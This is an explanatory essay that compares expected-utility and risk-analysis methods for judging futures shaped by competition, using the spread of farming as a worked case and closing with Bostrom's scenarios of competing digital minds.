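# Risk analysis and utility maximisation as ways of judging long-run futures shaped by competition

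## Two ways of judging a future that competition has shaped

Competition between states, firms, lineages or machines can produce a future that hardly anyone would have chosen. Whether such a future is bad, and how much anyone should give up to avoid it, depends partly on the method of judgement. Expected utility, which comes from economics and philosophy, multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Risk analysis, which comes from engineering and the regulation of dangerous industries, lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each scenario would be, and compares the result with what is tolerable. People who agree on all the facts can reach opposite conclusions if they use different methods.

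### A future that nobody chose

The usual term for a future shaped by competition is *evolutionary future*, which comes from Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. It means a future in which competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi's test compares the actual world with a hypothetical one in which the actors who were dominant before the competition began could deliberately choose the course of events. If the difference is large and lasting, the future is evolutionary, even if everyone who lives in it flourishes.

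Some neighbouring cases fall outside the term. A compromise that leaves every party a little dissatisfied counts as chosen if it is a bargain the dominant actors would have accepted. Markets and elections also count as chosen if somebody set up the competition for a purpose. Extinction is harder to classify. Assadi concedes that many extinction risks, including nuclear war, arise partly from the same failures to cooperate, but he reserves the term for uncontrolled competition in a world that has survived the near future.

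This can happen even if nobody acts foolishly. For example, suppose each of ten firms can adopt a practice that earns the adopter 3 and costs every firm, including the adopter, 1. Each firm gains 2 by adopting it, whatever the other nine do. But if all ten adopt it, each earns 3 and loses 10, which leaves it 7 worse off than if none had. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which one party gains from an act and the whole group bears the cost.

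Suppose one firm refuses on principle. It ends at −9, while the nine adopters end at −6. If firms with poorer results shrink or close, the scrupulous firm disappears and the practice becomes universal. This is a selection effect, the tendency of whatever spreads or survives best to become common, whatever anyone intended. Small advantages are enough if they last. Suppose 1% of a population follows a way of life, and its followers multiply 1% faster in each generation than everyone else. After about 920 generations they will make up 99% of the population, even if no individual ever changes their mind.

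Assadi describes two ways competitive pressure could shape the very long run. First, competition might settle into a stable equilibrium. If technology eventually stagnates, the practices that are advantageous at that point could stay advantageous indefinitely. Second, competition might change what actors want. A later opportunity to stop competing and choose a future would then come too late, because those choosing would already have the preferences that competition gave them.

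Present experience seems to count against this view. Many countries restrict civilian nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks they would compete better if they relaxed the rules. Constitutions and religious customs with no obvious competitive merit also persist. Assadi answers that technology has lately changed too fast for selection to sort out which institutions suit any one level of it, and that selection may get the time it needs if change slows down. He claims only that ruling out an evolutionary future would be a serious mistake. He names three things that could each, in principle, prevent one: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a lasting advantage of defence over attack.

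The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Allan Dafoe, who studies the governance of AI, coined the term *value erosion* for a loss of the second kind caused by competitive pressure. An evolutionary future could count as such a loss even if it had some value. As Assadi points out, it would only have to fall dramatically short of the ideal, and the best possible futures may be many times better than merely good ones. The ability to spread is different from value, so it would be odd if the two always went together. Still, the present world contains many good things and is largely a product of evolutionary processes. Assadi leaves the value of an evolutionary future as an open question, so any method of judging one has to deal with that uncertainty.

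### Expected utility

Expected utility theory ranks acts. In the standard version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o)

where the sum runs over every possible outcome o, P is the probability of that outcome if the agent chooses A, and U is the outcome's value. The best act is the one with the highest total.

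The Encyclopedia's example is a walk on a day with a 60% chance of rain. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella scores 5, getting wet scores 0, and walking dry with free hands scores 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, while leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the outcomes are instead scored 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 4.4, so the advice reverses. A ranking of outcomes is therefore too little information, because the sizes of the gaps matter. The choice of units and zero does not matter, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes which act comes out best. For long-run futures, scoring extinction at 0 and a very good future at 100 is therefore just a convention, but scoring a competitive future at 40 or at 70 on that scale is a substantial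 claim.

The expected utility formula applies to choices, but by definition nobody chooses an evolutionary future. The formula can therefore be used to rank the options of a government, coalition or movement that still has some influence over how likely each future is, but not to judge the process of competition itself.

It also needs probabilities. No one can count how often civilisations like ours have ended up in a given condition, so the probabilities have to be degrees of belief, which the theory allows.

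Utility maximisation's most awkward requirement is a value for every outcome. Many decision theorists treat utility as a measure of one agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on this reading, there is no clear way to compare one person's 10 with another's. The comparison is even harder when competition has changed the people. If utility means the preferences of those who lived beforehand, an evolutionary future scores, more or less by definition, below the future they would have chosen, and Assadi's neutral term is no longer neutral. If it means the preferences of the eventual inhabitants, the same future may score very well, since selection has fitted them to it. The philosopher John Broome offers a solution by treating utility as a measure of how good an outcome objectively is. The example further on adopts this reading, the one on which the value of a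 competitive future is a real unknown.

### Risk analysis

The classic definition of risk in engineering is the work of two consultants with experience of nuclear safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. The answer is a list of scenarios, and they identified the risk with the list itself:

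R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Here s is a scenario, p is its probability and x is the damage it does. Sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst, produces a risk curve, which shows the chance of damage at least as great as any chosen level.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. For a single scenario, the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. For many scenarios, it reduces the curve to its average, but they insisted that the risk is the whole curve. They then replaced the single curve with a family of curves to show how uncertain the analyst is about the frequencies.

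They also addressed the objection that any list of scenarios is finite and may omit the one that matters. They added a category, "other", whose probability the analyst estimates from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. This works to some extent for engineers, who can draw on many years of operation at many plants. It helps much less with the future of civilisation, because civilisation has only one history, still unfinished, and the unlisted scenarios could easily outweigh the listed ones.

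Turning such a list into a judgement requires three more things, and the first is a baseline. Kaplan and Garrick imagined an heir waiting to learn whether a relative has left one million dollars or two. The heir is uncertain but faces no risk, because neither result is a loss. Their example would change if the heir had already borrowed against the second million, because receiving only one could then be a loss. Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018) note in *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* that analysts often measure consequences against reference values such as plans or objectives. The choice of baseline is decisive in judging an evolutionary future. A competitive world that leaves people as well off as they are today involves no damage if the baseline is today. The same world may be a grave loss if the baseline is humanity's potential, as it is in Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

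A catastrophe threshold is the level of value below which an outcome counts as a catastrophe. Kaplan and Garrick set no such level. They observed that when two risk curves cross, nobody can readily say which risk is bigger. One way to decide is to pick a point on the scale of damage and compare the curves there. A well-known example in finance is the economist A. D. Roy's safety-first principle. *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) describes it as a rule for investors to minimise the probability of disaster, with the disaster level fixed in advance. Bostrom's maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, also uses a threshold. A threshold makes the list usable, but it discards most of the information that Kaplan and Garrick wanted to keep.

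The last requirement is a standard of tolerability, which sets how high a probability of catastrophe is too high. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has the best-known scheme. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, describes an unacceptable region, a broadly acceptable region, and a region between them where a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE (2025) is revising its guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles. Limits for one hazard do not automatically apply to another. HSE explained that other industries need not adopt precisely its nuclear limits, since hazards differ and some are arguably more readily acceptable. No industry is similar enough to the whole future of humanity to provide a limit for it.

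Kaplan and Garrick distrusted talk of acceptable risk because they thought no risk is acceptable in isolation. A sensible person takes a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and refuses even a small one if the same benefits are available more safely. The acceptable risk is whatever risk comes with the best option overall. They also showed how to apply a utility function to a risk curve and average the result, but warned that averaging destroys a lot of information. Used this way, risk analysis is an input to a decision and hardly competes with expected utility, but the two conflict when the probability of catastrophe alone decides the choice.

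### One choice, two thresholds

Suppose that a group of states can either leave competition alone or push for coordination. Extinction and permanent tyranny are both worth 0, a chosen good future is worth 100, and a competitive future is worth an unknown amount v. The numbers are invented. Pushing for coordination adds to the chance of tyranny, which reflects Assadi's warning that moving towards global government raises the risk of global despotism.

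| Outcome | Value | Probability if left alone | Probability with a push for coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Tyranny | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| Competitive future | v | 80% | 30% |
| Chosen good future | 100 | 10% | 40% |

Leaving competition alone has an expected utility of 0.8v + 10, and pushing for coordination has an expected utility of 0.3v + 40. Coordination has the higher expected utility when v is below 60. The threshold is 60 because coordination lowers the probability of the competitive future by 50 percentage points and raises that of the chosen future by 30, which is 60% of 50.

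A strict form of risk analysis chooses the option with the lower probability of catastrophe. If catastrophe means an outcome worth 0, its probability is 10% when competition is left alone and 30% under coordination. The rule therefore favours leaving competition alone for every v above 0, even a v of 1, where the world has an 80% chance of ending up barely better than dead. The two frames then disagree for every v between 0 and 60.

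Suppose a catastrophe is any outcome worth less than 50. If v is below 50, the competitive future counts as a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then 90% if competition is left alone and 60% with coordination, so the rule favours coordination, as expected utility does. If v is 50 or more, the chances return to 10% and 30%, and the rule favours leaving competition alone. Expected utility still favours coordination until v reaches 60, so the two frames disagree only for v from 50 up to 60.

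| v | Expected utility, left alone | Expected utility, coordination | Chance of catastrophe (worth 0), left alone / coordination | Chance of catastrophe (worth under 50), left alone / coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26 | **46** | **10%** / 30% | 90% / **60%** |
| 40 | 42 | **52** | **10%** / 30% | 90% / **60%** |
| 55 | 54 | **56.5** | **10%** / 30% | **10%** / 30% |
| 70 | **66** | 61 | **10%** / 30% | **10%** / 30% |

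(Bold marks the better option under each rule.)

The probabilities in the underlying example are the same in the last two columns, and only the set of outcomes labelled "catastrophe" changes. For any threshold above 0 and up to 100, the risk-analysis rule favours coordination exactly when v is below the threshold, so the two frames agree for every v only if the threshold happens to be set at 60. A threshold of 80 would reverse the disagreement. With v at 70, risk analysis would favour coordination and expected utility would not.

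Changing the probabilities while keeping the threshold fixed has a much weaker effect on the risk analysis. If the chance of tyranny falls from 20% to 1% and the other 19 points go to the chosen good future, coordination becomes a far better prospect, and expected utility favours it for every v below 98. With the threshold at 0, risk analysis still favours leaving competition alone, with a 10% risk against 11% for coordination. In this analysis, no gain elsewhere can compensate for any chance of tyranny that coordination adds.

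The zero threshold is hard to defend for anyone who accepts Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Under that definition, a permanent and drastic loss of potential is a catastrophe even if a good deal of value survives, and a threshold of 0 excludes every such case. Zero also has no meaning of its own, since a utility scale can start anywhere, so the threshold has to be tied to a describable condition of the world. A threshold of 50 fits Bostrom's definition better, but it treats nearly equal futures very differently. A competitive future worth 49 counts the same as extinction, one worth 51 counts the same as the best future available, and the recommendation flips between them. Given how little anyone knows about v, an analyst probably could not say with confidence which side of the threshold a real future falls on.

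### Risk analysis and risk aversion

Risk analysis is a procedure, and using it does not require risk aversion, which is an attitude that gives worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. Aven and colleagues list the two under separate headings. These results are therefore not a contest between boldness and caution with risk analysis on the side of caution.

An expected-utility maximiser can be as risk-averse as anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 on average, yet it makes sense for a rich man to buy it at 9,000 and for a pauper to refuse, because each extra ducat matters less the more one has. The pauper's utilities already reflect his caution, so he maximises expected utility by refusing.

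To make the same adjustment in the coordination example, suppose a cautious judge counts the square root of each outcome's value, so that 100 counts as 10 and 36 as 6. Leaving competition alone now scores 0.8√v + 1 and coordination scores 0.3√v + 4, which lowers the switching point from v = 60 to v = 36. Risk aversion makes this judge warier of coordination because coordination has the higher probability of an outcome worth zero. If the competitive future is worth 40, plain expected utility and risk analysis with its line at 50 both recommend coordination, while the risk-averse judge recommends leaving competition alone. Risk analysis could hardly favour coordination here if it were a form of risk aversion.

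The two methods disagree because a threshold encourages gambling by those who expect to finish below it. With the line at 50 and v at 40, the competitive future already counts as a catastrophe, so trading a good part of its probability for a 20% chance of tyranny does not raise the probability of catastrophe, provided that the chance of a chosen good future rises. Economists know this pattern from investment. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, studied investors who care only about their expected wealth and their probability of ruin. Such an investor never buys a fair gamble with any chance of ruin when above the survival level, but seeks risk when below it. Arzac cited research on Pakistani farmers and American oil prospectors as evidence of this risk-seeking.

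Arzac's paper also shows how far the two frames are compatible. A fixed cap on the probability of ruin, such as a regulator's absolute limit, conflicts with expected utility. No increase in expected wealth can compensate for exceeding the cap even slightly, which violates two of the theory's axioms, continuity and independence. (Roughly, continuity requires that a small enough chance of a bad outcome can always be outweighed, and independence requires that mixing two options with the same third prospect doesn't change their ranking.) Minimising the probability of catastrophe, by contrast, is equivalent to maximising expected utility on a very crude scale, where every catastrophe scores 0 and everything else scores 1. Described this way, the disagreement in the coordination example is entirely about values.

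Arzac, building on a result by the economist Harry Markowitz, analysed a compromise between the crude scale and the full one. Anyone who accepts the axioms and cares only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin must value outcomes at face value and subtract a fixed penalty from those below the threshold. The size of the penalty measures how much weight the threshold carries. In the coordination example with the threshold at 50, any penalty above 25 makes expected utility agree with risk analysis at every v. With the threshold at 0, full agreement takes a penalty of 150. Anyone who would follow the zero threshold whatever the competitive future was worth is in effect scoring extinction and tyranny at −150, on a scale where the best available future scores 100.

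## The spread of farming

The spread of farming is Assadi's historical example of a change that competition drove and nobody chose, and people can now judge it knowing how it turned out. Almost everyone lived by hunting and gathering about 12,000 years ago, and by farming thousands of years later. Early farmers seem to have been shorter and sicker than foragers in many places, yet farming spread across most of the world, and modern wealth depends on it.

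### How farming displaced foraging

Farming had an advantage over foraging because it produced more food from the same area of land. Suppose a valley can feed either 100 foragers or 500 farmers. If one person in four can fight, the foragers have 25 fighters and the farmers have 125. Even if poor health made each farmer only half as effective as a forager, the farmers would still be two and a half times as strong.

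In Assadi's account, growing populations led farmers to fight foragers over land, and the farmers tended to win. The foragers then moved away, died or took up farming. Thousands of years of such contests could make farming nearly universal without improving anyone's life.

In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, the economist Samuel Bowles (2011) describes two further advantages of farming. Farming families moved around less, which made children easier to raise. They also had stored food and livestock worth stealing, which may have led them to invest more in weapons that they could then use to encroach on their neighbours.

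Poor health and population growth may have had a common cause. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics across the transition to farming in the central Mediterranean* reports that early farmers had smaller bodies while their population grew, and attributes the population growth to higher fertility and shorter gaps between births. It suggests that the farmers' bodies may have diverted energy from bodily growth to reproduction, or to fighting disease. If the first explanation is right, the same change led to both smaller bodies and a larger population.

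DNA evidence supports the view that farmers themselves spread, not just the idea of farming. *Ancient genomics*, a review of ancient DNA research, describes an early farmer who lived in Sweden about 5,000 years ago and was genetically closer to southern Europeans than to three foragers who lived there at the time. If local foragers had just taken up farming, the farmer should have been genetically closer to them. One genome is weak evidence, but others also point to large population movements across prehistoric Europe. The newcomers also had children with foragers, so some later farmers had forager ancestors. DNA cannot show how often farmers took land by force and how often they simply outnumbered the people around them.

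### What an hour's work produced

A simpler explanation is that farming was an easier way to make a living. Bowles tested this by estimating how many calories an hour of work produced. He used data on recent foragers and on farmers with plenty of land and only hand tools, along with some archaeological evidence. He counted the time spent processing food and the labour that went into seed and into grain lost in storage.

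Cultivation yielded an average of 1,041 kilocalories an hour, and foraging yielded 1,662. At those rates, someone who needs 2,000 kilocalories a day has to work about 1 hour 55 minutes as a farmer or 1 hour 12 minutes as a forager.

Most of the known biases in these data favour farming. Recent farmers have metal tools and crops that people have improved for thousands of years. Only 46% of a harvest of wild einkorn, an early wheat, is edible, compared with 76% for the modern domesticated plant. Recent foragers often live on poor land because farmers took the better land. One bias favours foraging, since the first farmers probably had even more land per worker than recent ones, and Bowles raised the farming figures by 7.9% to allow for it.

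The estimates are rough because the foraging figures vary widely and come from few cases. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than 0.5% of the time on one statistical test, but nearly 8% of the time on another. Bowles concludes only that the evidence is inconsistent with the view that early farming generally produced more per hour than foraging.

Farming also made the food supply riskier, because it relied on a few crops instead of many wild species. Some researchers measure this risk by setting a survival minimum and calculating the chance of falling below it, like a catastrophe threshold on a small scale. Bowles considered any such minimum arbitrary. He used a curve on which each extra unit of resources adds less to reproductive success than the one before, so a bad year does more harm than an equally good year does good. Bernoulli applied the same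 idea to the pauper and the lottery ticket.

Bowles estimated the curve from records of women farming in Kenya. In his illustration, a woman with 17 acres would raise about 7.08 children to the age of five if every year were average. If good and bad years were equally likely, she could expect to raise 6.80, the same number as with 12 acres and no risk. The risk is therefore equivalent to losing 29% of her land. His actual estimates assume two crops for farmers and nine wild species for foragers, which reduces the equivalent loss to 8% for farmers and 2% for foragers. Adjusting for risk and for the delay between work and harvest lowers farming's hourly yield from 63% to 58% of foraging's.

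The 8% loss is an average over good and bad years, so it can hide severe losses in the bad ones. Foragers who have a bad week can get food from luckier neighbours, but farmers who depend on the same weather tend to have a bad year, or even a bad decade, together. A risk analyst would want to know how often a whole village starved, and Kaplan and Garrick feared that averaging would destroy this kind of information.

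### Farming by choice

Some people probably did choose to farm. Suppose a forager gets 3,000 kilocalories from the best hour of the day and 600 from the worst. Replacing the worst hour with gardening that yields 1,000 would then produce more food, even if foraging is more productive on average. Bowles finds this a convincing account of why the first farmers started.

Bowles does not think this explains why people gave up foraging almost entirely. As people farm more, they keep only the most rewarding kinds of foraging, while each new plot is further away or on worse land. So although a small garden was worth more than the foraging it replaced, further plots eventually are not. Bowles argues that a few groups in unusual conditions came to depend on farming, and then grew and spread.

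The change was often slow. Bowles cites evidence that domesticating rice in China took as long as 5,000 years. *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering to Plant Domestication in the Fertile Crescent* argues that a slow transition probably consisted of distinct steps, each giving people a little more control over their food plants. People could have had good reasons for every step without knowing where the steps led. A family that did well from its first garden might raise more children, and after enough generations there would be too many people to go back to foraging.

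So even if people took each step towards farming voluntarily, the result was not a chosen future in Assadi's sense. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

### How unhealthy were early farmers?

Assadi cites Larsen (1995) and Lambert (2009) for the claim that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Much of the evidence for such claims is about height, because malnutrition and disease in childhood can stunt growth. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declining height in 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas. In some regions, however, height stayed the same or increased.

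Migration could have lowered average height without anyone's health getting worse, if farmers with genes for shorter bodies replaced taller foragers. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found evidence for this in Europe, where foragers were genetically tall and genetic height dropped sharply when farming arrived.

Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the two effects by studying both bones and DNA from 167 Europeans who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. They estimated each person's height from the long bones and compared it with the height predicted from the person's DNA. The prediction used a polygenic score, which adds up the effects of many genetic variants linked to height in modern people.

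Relative to these predictions, people from the Neolithic, the period when farming arrived, were 3.82 cm shorter than people from earlier periods. Chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. When the researchers also adjusted for broader genetic ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm, which chance would produce about 12% of the time. They think the second adjustment is excessive because it partly counts the same genes twice, but they still advise caution. The sample included only 23 people from before the Neolithic, and the polygenic score explained just 8% of the variation in height.

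A larger study, *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence on the stature of prehistoric Europeans* (Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues, 2025), compared thigh bones and DNA from 659 people across western Eurasia and points to a smaller effect. Neolithic people were only modestly shorter than their predecessors, and genes explained at least part of the difference. In Europe, at least, the evidence from height no longer supports a dramatic decline in health.

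Signs of childhood stress in bones and teeth, which also tend to be more common among early farmers, add to the evidence from height. Bowles, writing in New Scientist (2011), suggested that farmers may have fallen ill because they lived close to one another and to their animals, so poor food need not be the cause. Farming seems likely to have harmed health in many places, but the size of the harm is uncertain and varied by region.

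### Three dates of judgement

A risk analysis carried out when farming began, with a forager's life as the baseline, would have included failed harvests, infectious disease, poor growth and longer working hours among the risks. On health alone, farming would have looked worse than foraging.

The advice changes for a single band of foragers whose neighbours already farm. If that band refuses to farm, it risks losing its land, which could easily be worse than losing a few centimetres of height. Every band could therefore have good reason to adopt a practice that left foragers as a whole worse off, as each of the ten firms did in the earlier example. An analysis for all foragers could have recommended that nobody farm, but no one had the power to act on it.

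The results of utility maximisation can differ from those of the risk analysis even at this first date. If five times as many people each have a life 30% less good, total utility is 3.5 times as high, provided that the added lives are worth living, while average utility is 30% lower.

After several thousand years, the physical harm looks smaller. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming in Central/Southeast Europe*, studied 407 adult skeletons and described impaired growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. Marciniak and colleagues also found that, relative to genetic predictions, people were 1.95 cm taller in the Copper Age than in the Neolithic, 2.70 cm taller in the Bronze Age and 3.27 cm taller in the Iron Age. But adjusting for ancestry cut the overall gap between Neolithic and later people to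 0.38 cm, so migration could explain much of this apparent recovery.

Other measures of health did not all improve. In the same study, the share of people with a growth defect in their tooth enamel rose from 28% in the Neolithic to 76% in the Bronze Age, while the share with porous lesions on the skull fell from 68% to 24%. These figures come from a few dozen skeletons, but they are a reason not to treat height as a summary of health.

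Selection may have caused some of the recovery. Western University's *Milk consumption increased ancient human body size, finds study* (2023) describes a comparison of 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites. Between 7,000 and 2,000 years ago, people became larger in regions where genes for digesting milk in adulthood became common, against the trend elsewhere. Micó Pérez and colleagues also found that ancient people with such a gene were taller. If the gene spread because its carriers had more surviving children, farming came to suit people partly because those it suited best left more descendants.

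A risk analysis at this second date would include new risks. *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution* describes how social hierarchy, control over resources and armed conflict increased as populations grew, and how famine and violence became permanent threats. The choice of baseline would also be less obvious, because a Bronze Age farmer might still be worse off than foragers but no worse off than the farmer's own great-grandparents.

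Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points to enormous improvements in lifespan, productivity and knowledge over the past few hundred years. People in rich countries are now far better off than any early farmer, and probably better off than most foragers. Later wealth can therefore reverse the judgment that farming made people worse off, if people today are compared with those who lived before farming.

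The answer is less clear if the judgement covers everyone who lived in between. Suppose a forager's life is worth 10, a farmer's life before industry is worth 7, and a modern life is worth 30. If modern lives make up a share s of all lives since farming began, the average is 7 + 23s, which exceeds 10 only if s is more than about 13%. Modern prosperity has lasted about 200 of the past 12,000 years, or less than 2%, so the answer depends heavily on how much larger modern populations are. Even if the average exceeds 10, the people who gained are different from those whose lives were made worse.

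The modern verdict may also be temporary. Assadi credits the economist Robin Hanson with the argument that today's wealth is a brief interlude. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then push it back to subsistence. Bostrom writes that the greatest existential risks now come from technology, so a risk analysis that counts extinction as the catastrophe would have to include dangers that foragers could not have created.

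It is hard to see how anyone could have foreseen the later benefits of farming. An expected-utility calculation at the time of adoption would have needed a probability for antibiotics and electric light, which nobody could have described. Even perfect foresight might not have changed much, because people discount distant benefits. Bowles uses a discount rate of 2% a year for the reproductive disadvantage of waiting, and a rate ten times higher for ordinary human impatience. Even at 2%, a benefit 1,000 years away is worth less than three billionths of the same benefit today. The later wealth is therefore a reason for people now to be glad that farming spread, but not a reason anyone had to adopt it at the time.

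### What survivors can infer

The spread of farming may be weak evidence that competitive transitions turn out well in the end. Bostrom describes a more general "Panglossian view", which holds that biological, cultural and technological evolution will probably continue to produce progress because it has done so thus far. His first objection is that the progress may have been luck, and that an observation selection effect keeps us from seeing the failures. In his example, life on 99.9% of the planets where it arises goes extinct before it produces anyone able to wonder about their origins. The people on the remaining 0.1% would still look back on an unbroken record of success.

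Under one hypothesis, 90% of planets with life produce intelligent observers, and under another only 0.1% do. An outsider who picks a planet with life at random and finds observers there has strong evidence for the first hypothesis, which makes that finding 900 times as likely. But the observers themselves are bound to find that they live on a planet where observers evolved, whichever hypothesis is true, so in Bostrom's view the finding does not help them decide between the two.

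Some philosophers reject this reasoning because they think a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers, which would restore the factor of 900. The dispute is unresolved, so past success is at best contested evidence that the odds were good.

The argument applies only partly to farming, because it covers only outcomes that leave nobody to observe them, such as extinction. If farming had led to permanent misery, people would still be around to notice, as they were during the many centuries when most farmers were poor. The fact that some people eventually became rich is therefore real evidence that a harmful transition can later turn out well. But it is evidence from a single case, the foragers who lost their land left no written judgment of it, and the people judging it now descend largely from the winners.

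Bostrom's second objection is that even if past progress was almost inevitable, it might not continue. He argues that agnosticism fits the evidence better than confidence, but does not predict that progress will stop. The farming case supports him. Farming communities could compete only if their members were healthy enough to work, raise children and hold territory, which limited how far competition could damage human welfare. That limit would disappear in the futures that worry Bostrom most, where the successful competitors need not be human or even conscious.

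## Digital minds that evolve without control, and the case for a single global authority

Bostrom's two scenarios begin with the emulation, a hypothetical computer copy of a particular human brain that thinks and acts like the original. An emulation could copy itself almost at once, and each copy would start as an adult. Bostrom thinks a population of emulations could double in days or less, so selection could change it as much in a few years as it changes humans over many generations.

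### Outsourced minds and joyless work

In the outsourcing scenario, researchers learn to separate a mind into modules and to connect modules from different minds. An emulation that needed to do accounts could then rent an arithmetic module instead of learning arithmetic. Later it could rent language skills, and eventually the ability to make decisions about its own life. An emulation that insisted on doing everything itself would be less efficient than its rivals, and over time they would displace it.

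The result might contain no human-like minds. Bostrom compares the new combinations of modules to corporations and states, which are complex and capable but, most people assume, have no consciousness beyond that of their members. If the same were true of the combinations, there could be a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody in it whose welfare mattered. This would be a catastrophe because none of the machines would be conscious. Bostrom does not object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a mind that runs on silicon can matter as much as one made of neurons.

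The scenario might not occur if a mathematics module works well only with a language module built to fit it, because the most efficient unit might then be about as complex as a human mind. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no reason to be confident of it. Joe Carlsmith raises another doubt in a 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition. Any intelligent agent that can model itself and the world may be conscious, in which case competition could not remove consciousness without also removing intelligence. He regards the question as open.

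In Bostrom's other scenario, minds remain conscious but stop doing anything worthwhile. Humour, love, games, art and friendship, or at least the dispositions behind them, were useful to our ancestors but may not be useful to emulations. The most successful workers of the future might do nothing but intense, repetitive labour to improve what Bostrom calls "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

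Current behaviour is poor evidence against this, because people are not well adapted to present conditions. Bostrom points out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and few men do. If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, people would probably evolve a stronger desire for children or an aversion to contraception. Culture could act faster than genes. In the data he cites, women among the Hutterites, a Christian sect that rejects birth control, averaged nine children.

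Art and play might survive as signals. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow it, and an expensive party may show that its host can afford it. Bostrom doubts that art and play will survive this way, but he can't rule it out. Much animal display serves sexual selection, and emulations would not need sex to reproduce. Bank lenders already prefer financial statements to expensive watches, and future auditors might inspect a mind directly instead of relying on signals. Not every such signal is worth preserving, either. At Kwakiutl potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, for example, rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth.

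### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom uses the term *eudaemonic agents* for beings that keep consciousness and pursue worthwhile activities for their own sake. More efficient rivals could drive them extinct by taking their resources, as usually happens when one species outcompetes another. But eudaemonic agents could also survive indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the world's population and wealth kept falling.

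Suppose one group keeps 100 units of resources forever while everyone else's holdings grow from 100 units to a million. The group's share falls from 50% to about 0.01%, although it has lost nothing. Bostrom still calls this kind of outcome a disaster, because the other resources could have supported worthwhile lives. A risk analysis would classify it as a disaster only if its baseline were humanity's potential rather than present holdings.

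### Changing which minds succeed

Bostrom argues that competitors do not deserve to inherit the world just because they are fitter, since a plague that killed every mammal would also have proved fitter, and nobody would think its victory a good thing. If competition does favour non-eudaemonic agents, the only remedies he sees are to stop them from arising or to change the conditions so that eudaemonic agents do at least as well.

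One way they could arise would be easy to block. Before running a new copy of an emulation, its owner could check that it matched the original exactly, which would eliminate random mutations. But new kinds of mind could also appear when modules combine, when someone enhances an ability, or when a mind learns and matures. To prevent all of that, a society might have to ban personal experiment and social change, and Bostrom thinks such a static world would be undesirable too.

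It would probably be too late anyway. Bostrom is sure that some people alive today would make many copies of themselves, and would gladly give up leisure, if that gave them an advantage. Given enough hardware, if just one person in a population of ten billion did this and the copies doubled every week, they would outnumber everyone else within 34 weeks. He knows of no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population.

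The remaining option is to change the conditions. A government could ban outsourcing, but Bostrom prefers to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continues where it is most productive. He does not want to eliminate non-eudaemonic agents, many of which would be harmless or useful. Robots without feelings might enlarge the economy so much that eudaemonic agents had a smaller share but more resources in total.

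Bostrom doubts that a free market would be enough to keep eudaemonic life going, even though people who value it can spend their own money on it. Non-eudaemonic agents might steal from eudaemonic ones, or influence governments to pass laws in their own favour. Some eudaemonic agents, or their offspring, might also lose their preference for eudaemonic life over time. And even if a million people want eudaemonic life to continue, each may contribute nothing, knowing that a single contribution makes almost no difference.

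### Why one country could not do it alone

A country that taxed outsourcing would produce less than a rival that did not. Suppose the two start with equal economies, and the tax reduces annual growth from 3% to 2%. After 500 years the rival's economy is about 130 times as large. Selection then returns, this time between countries. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe describes the same pressure between groups in general, where a fitter group eventually forces the others to adopt its ways or lose their resources to it. Bostrom says countries that foresaw this might abandon their eudaemonic policies long before a rival overtook them.

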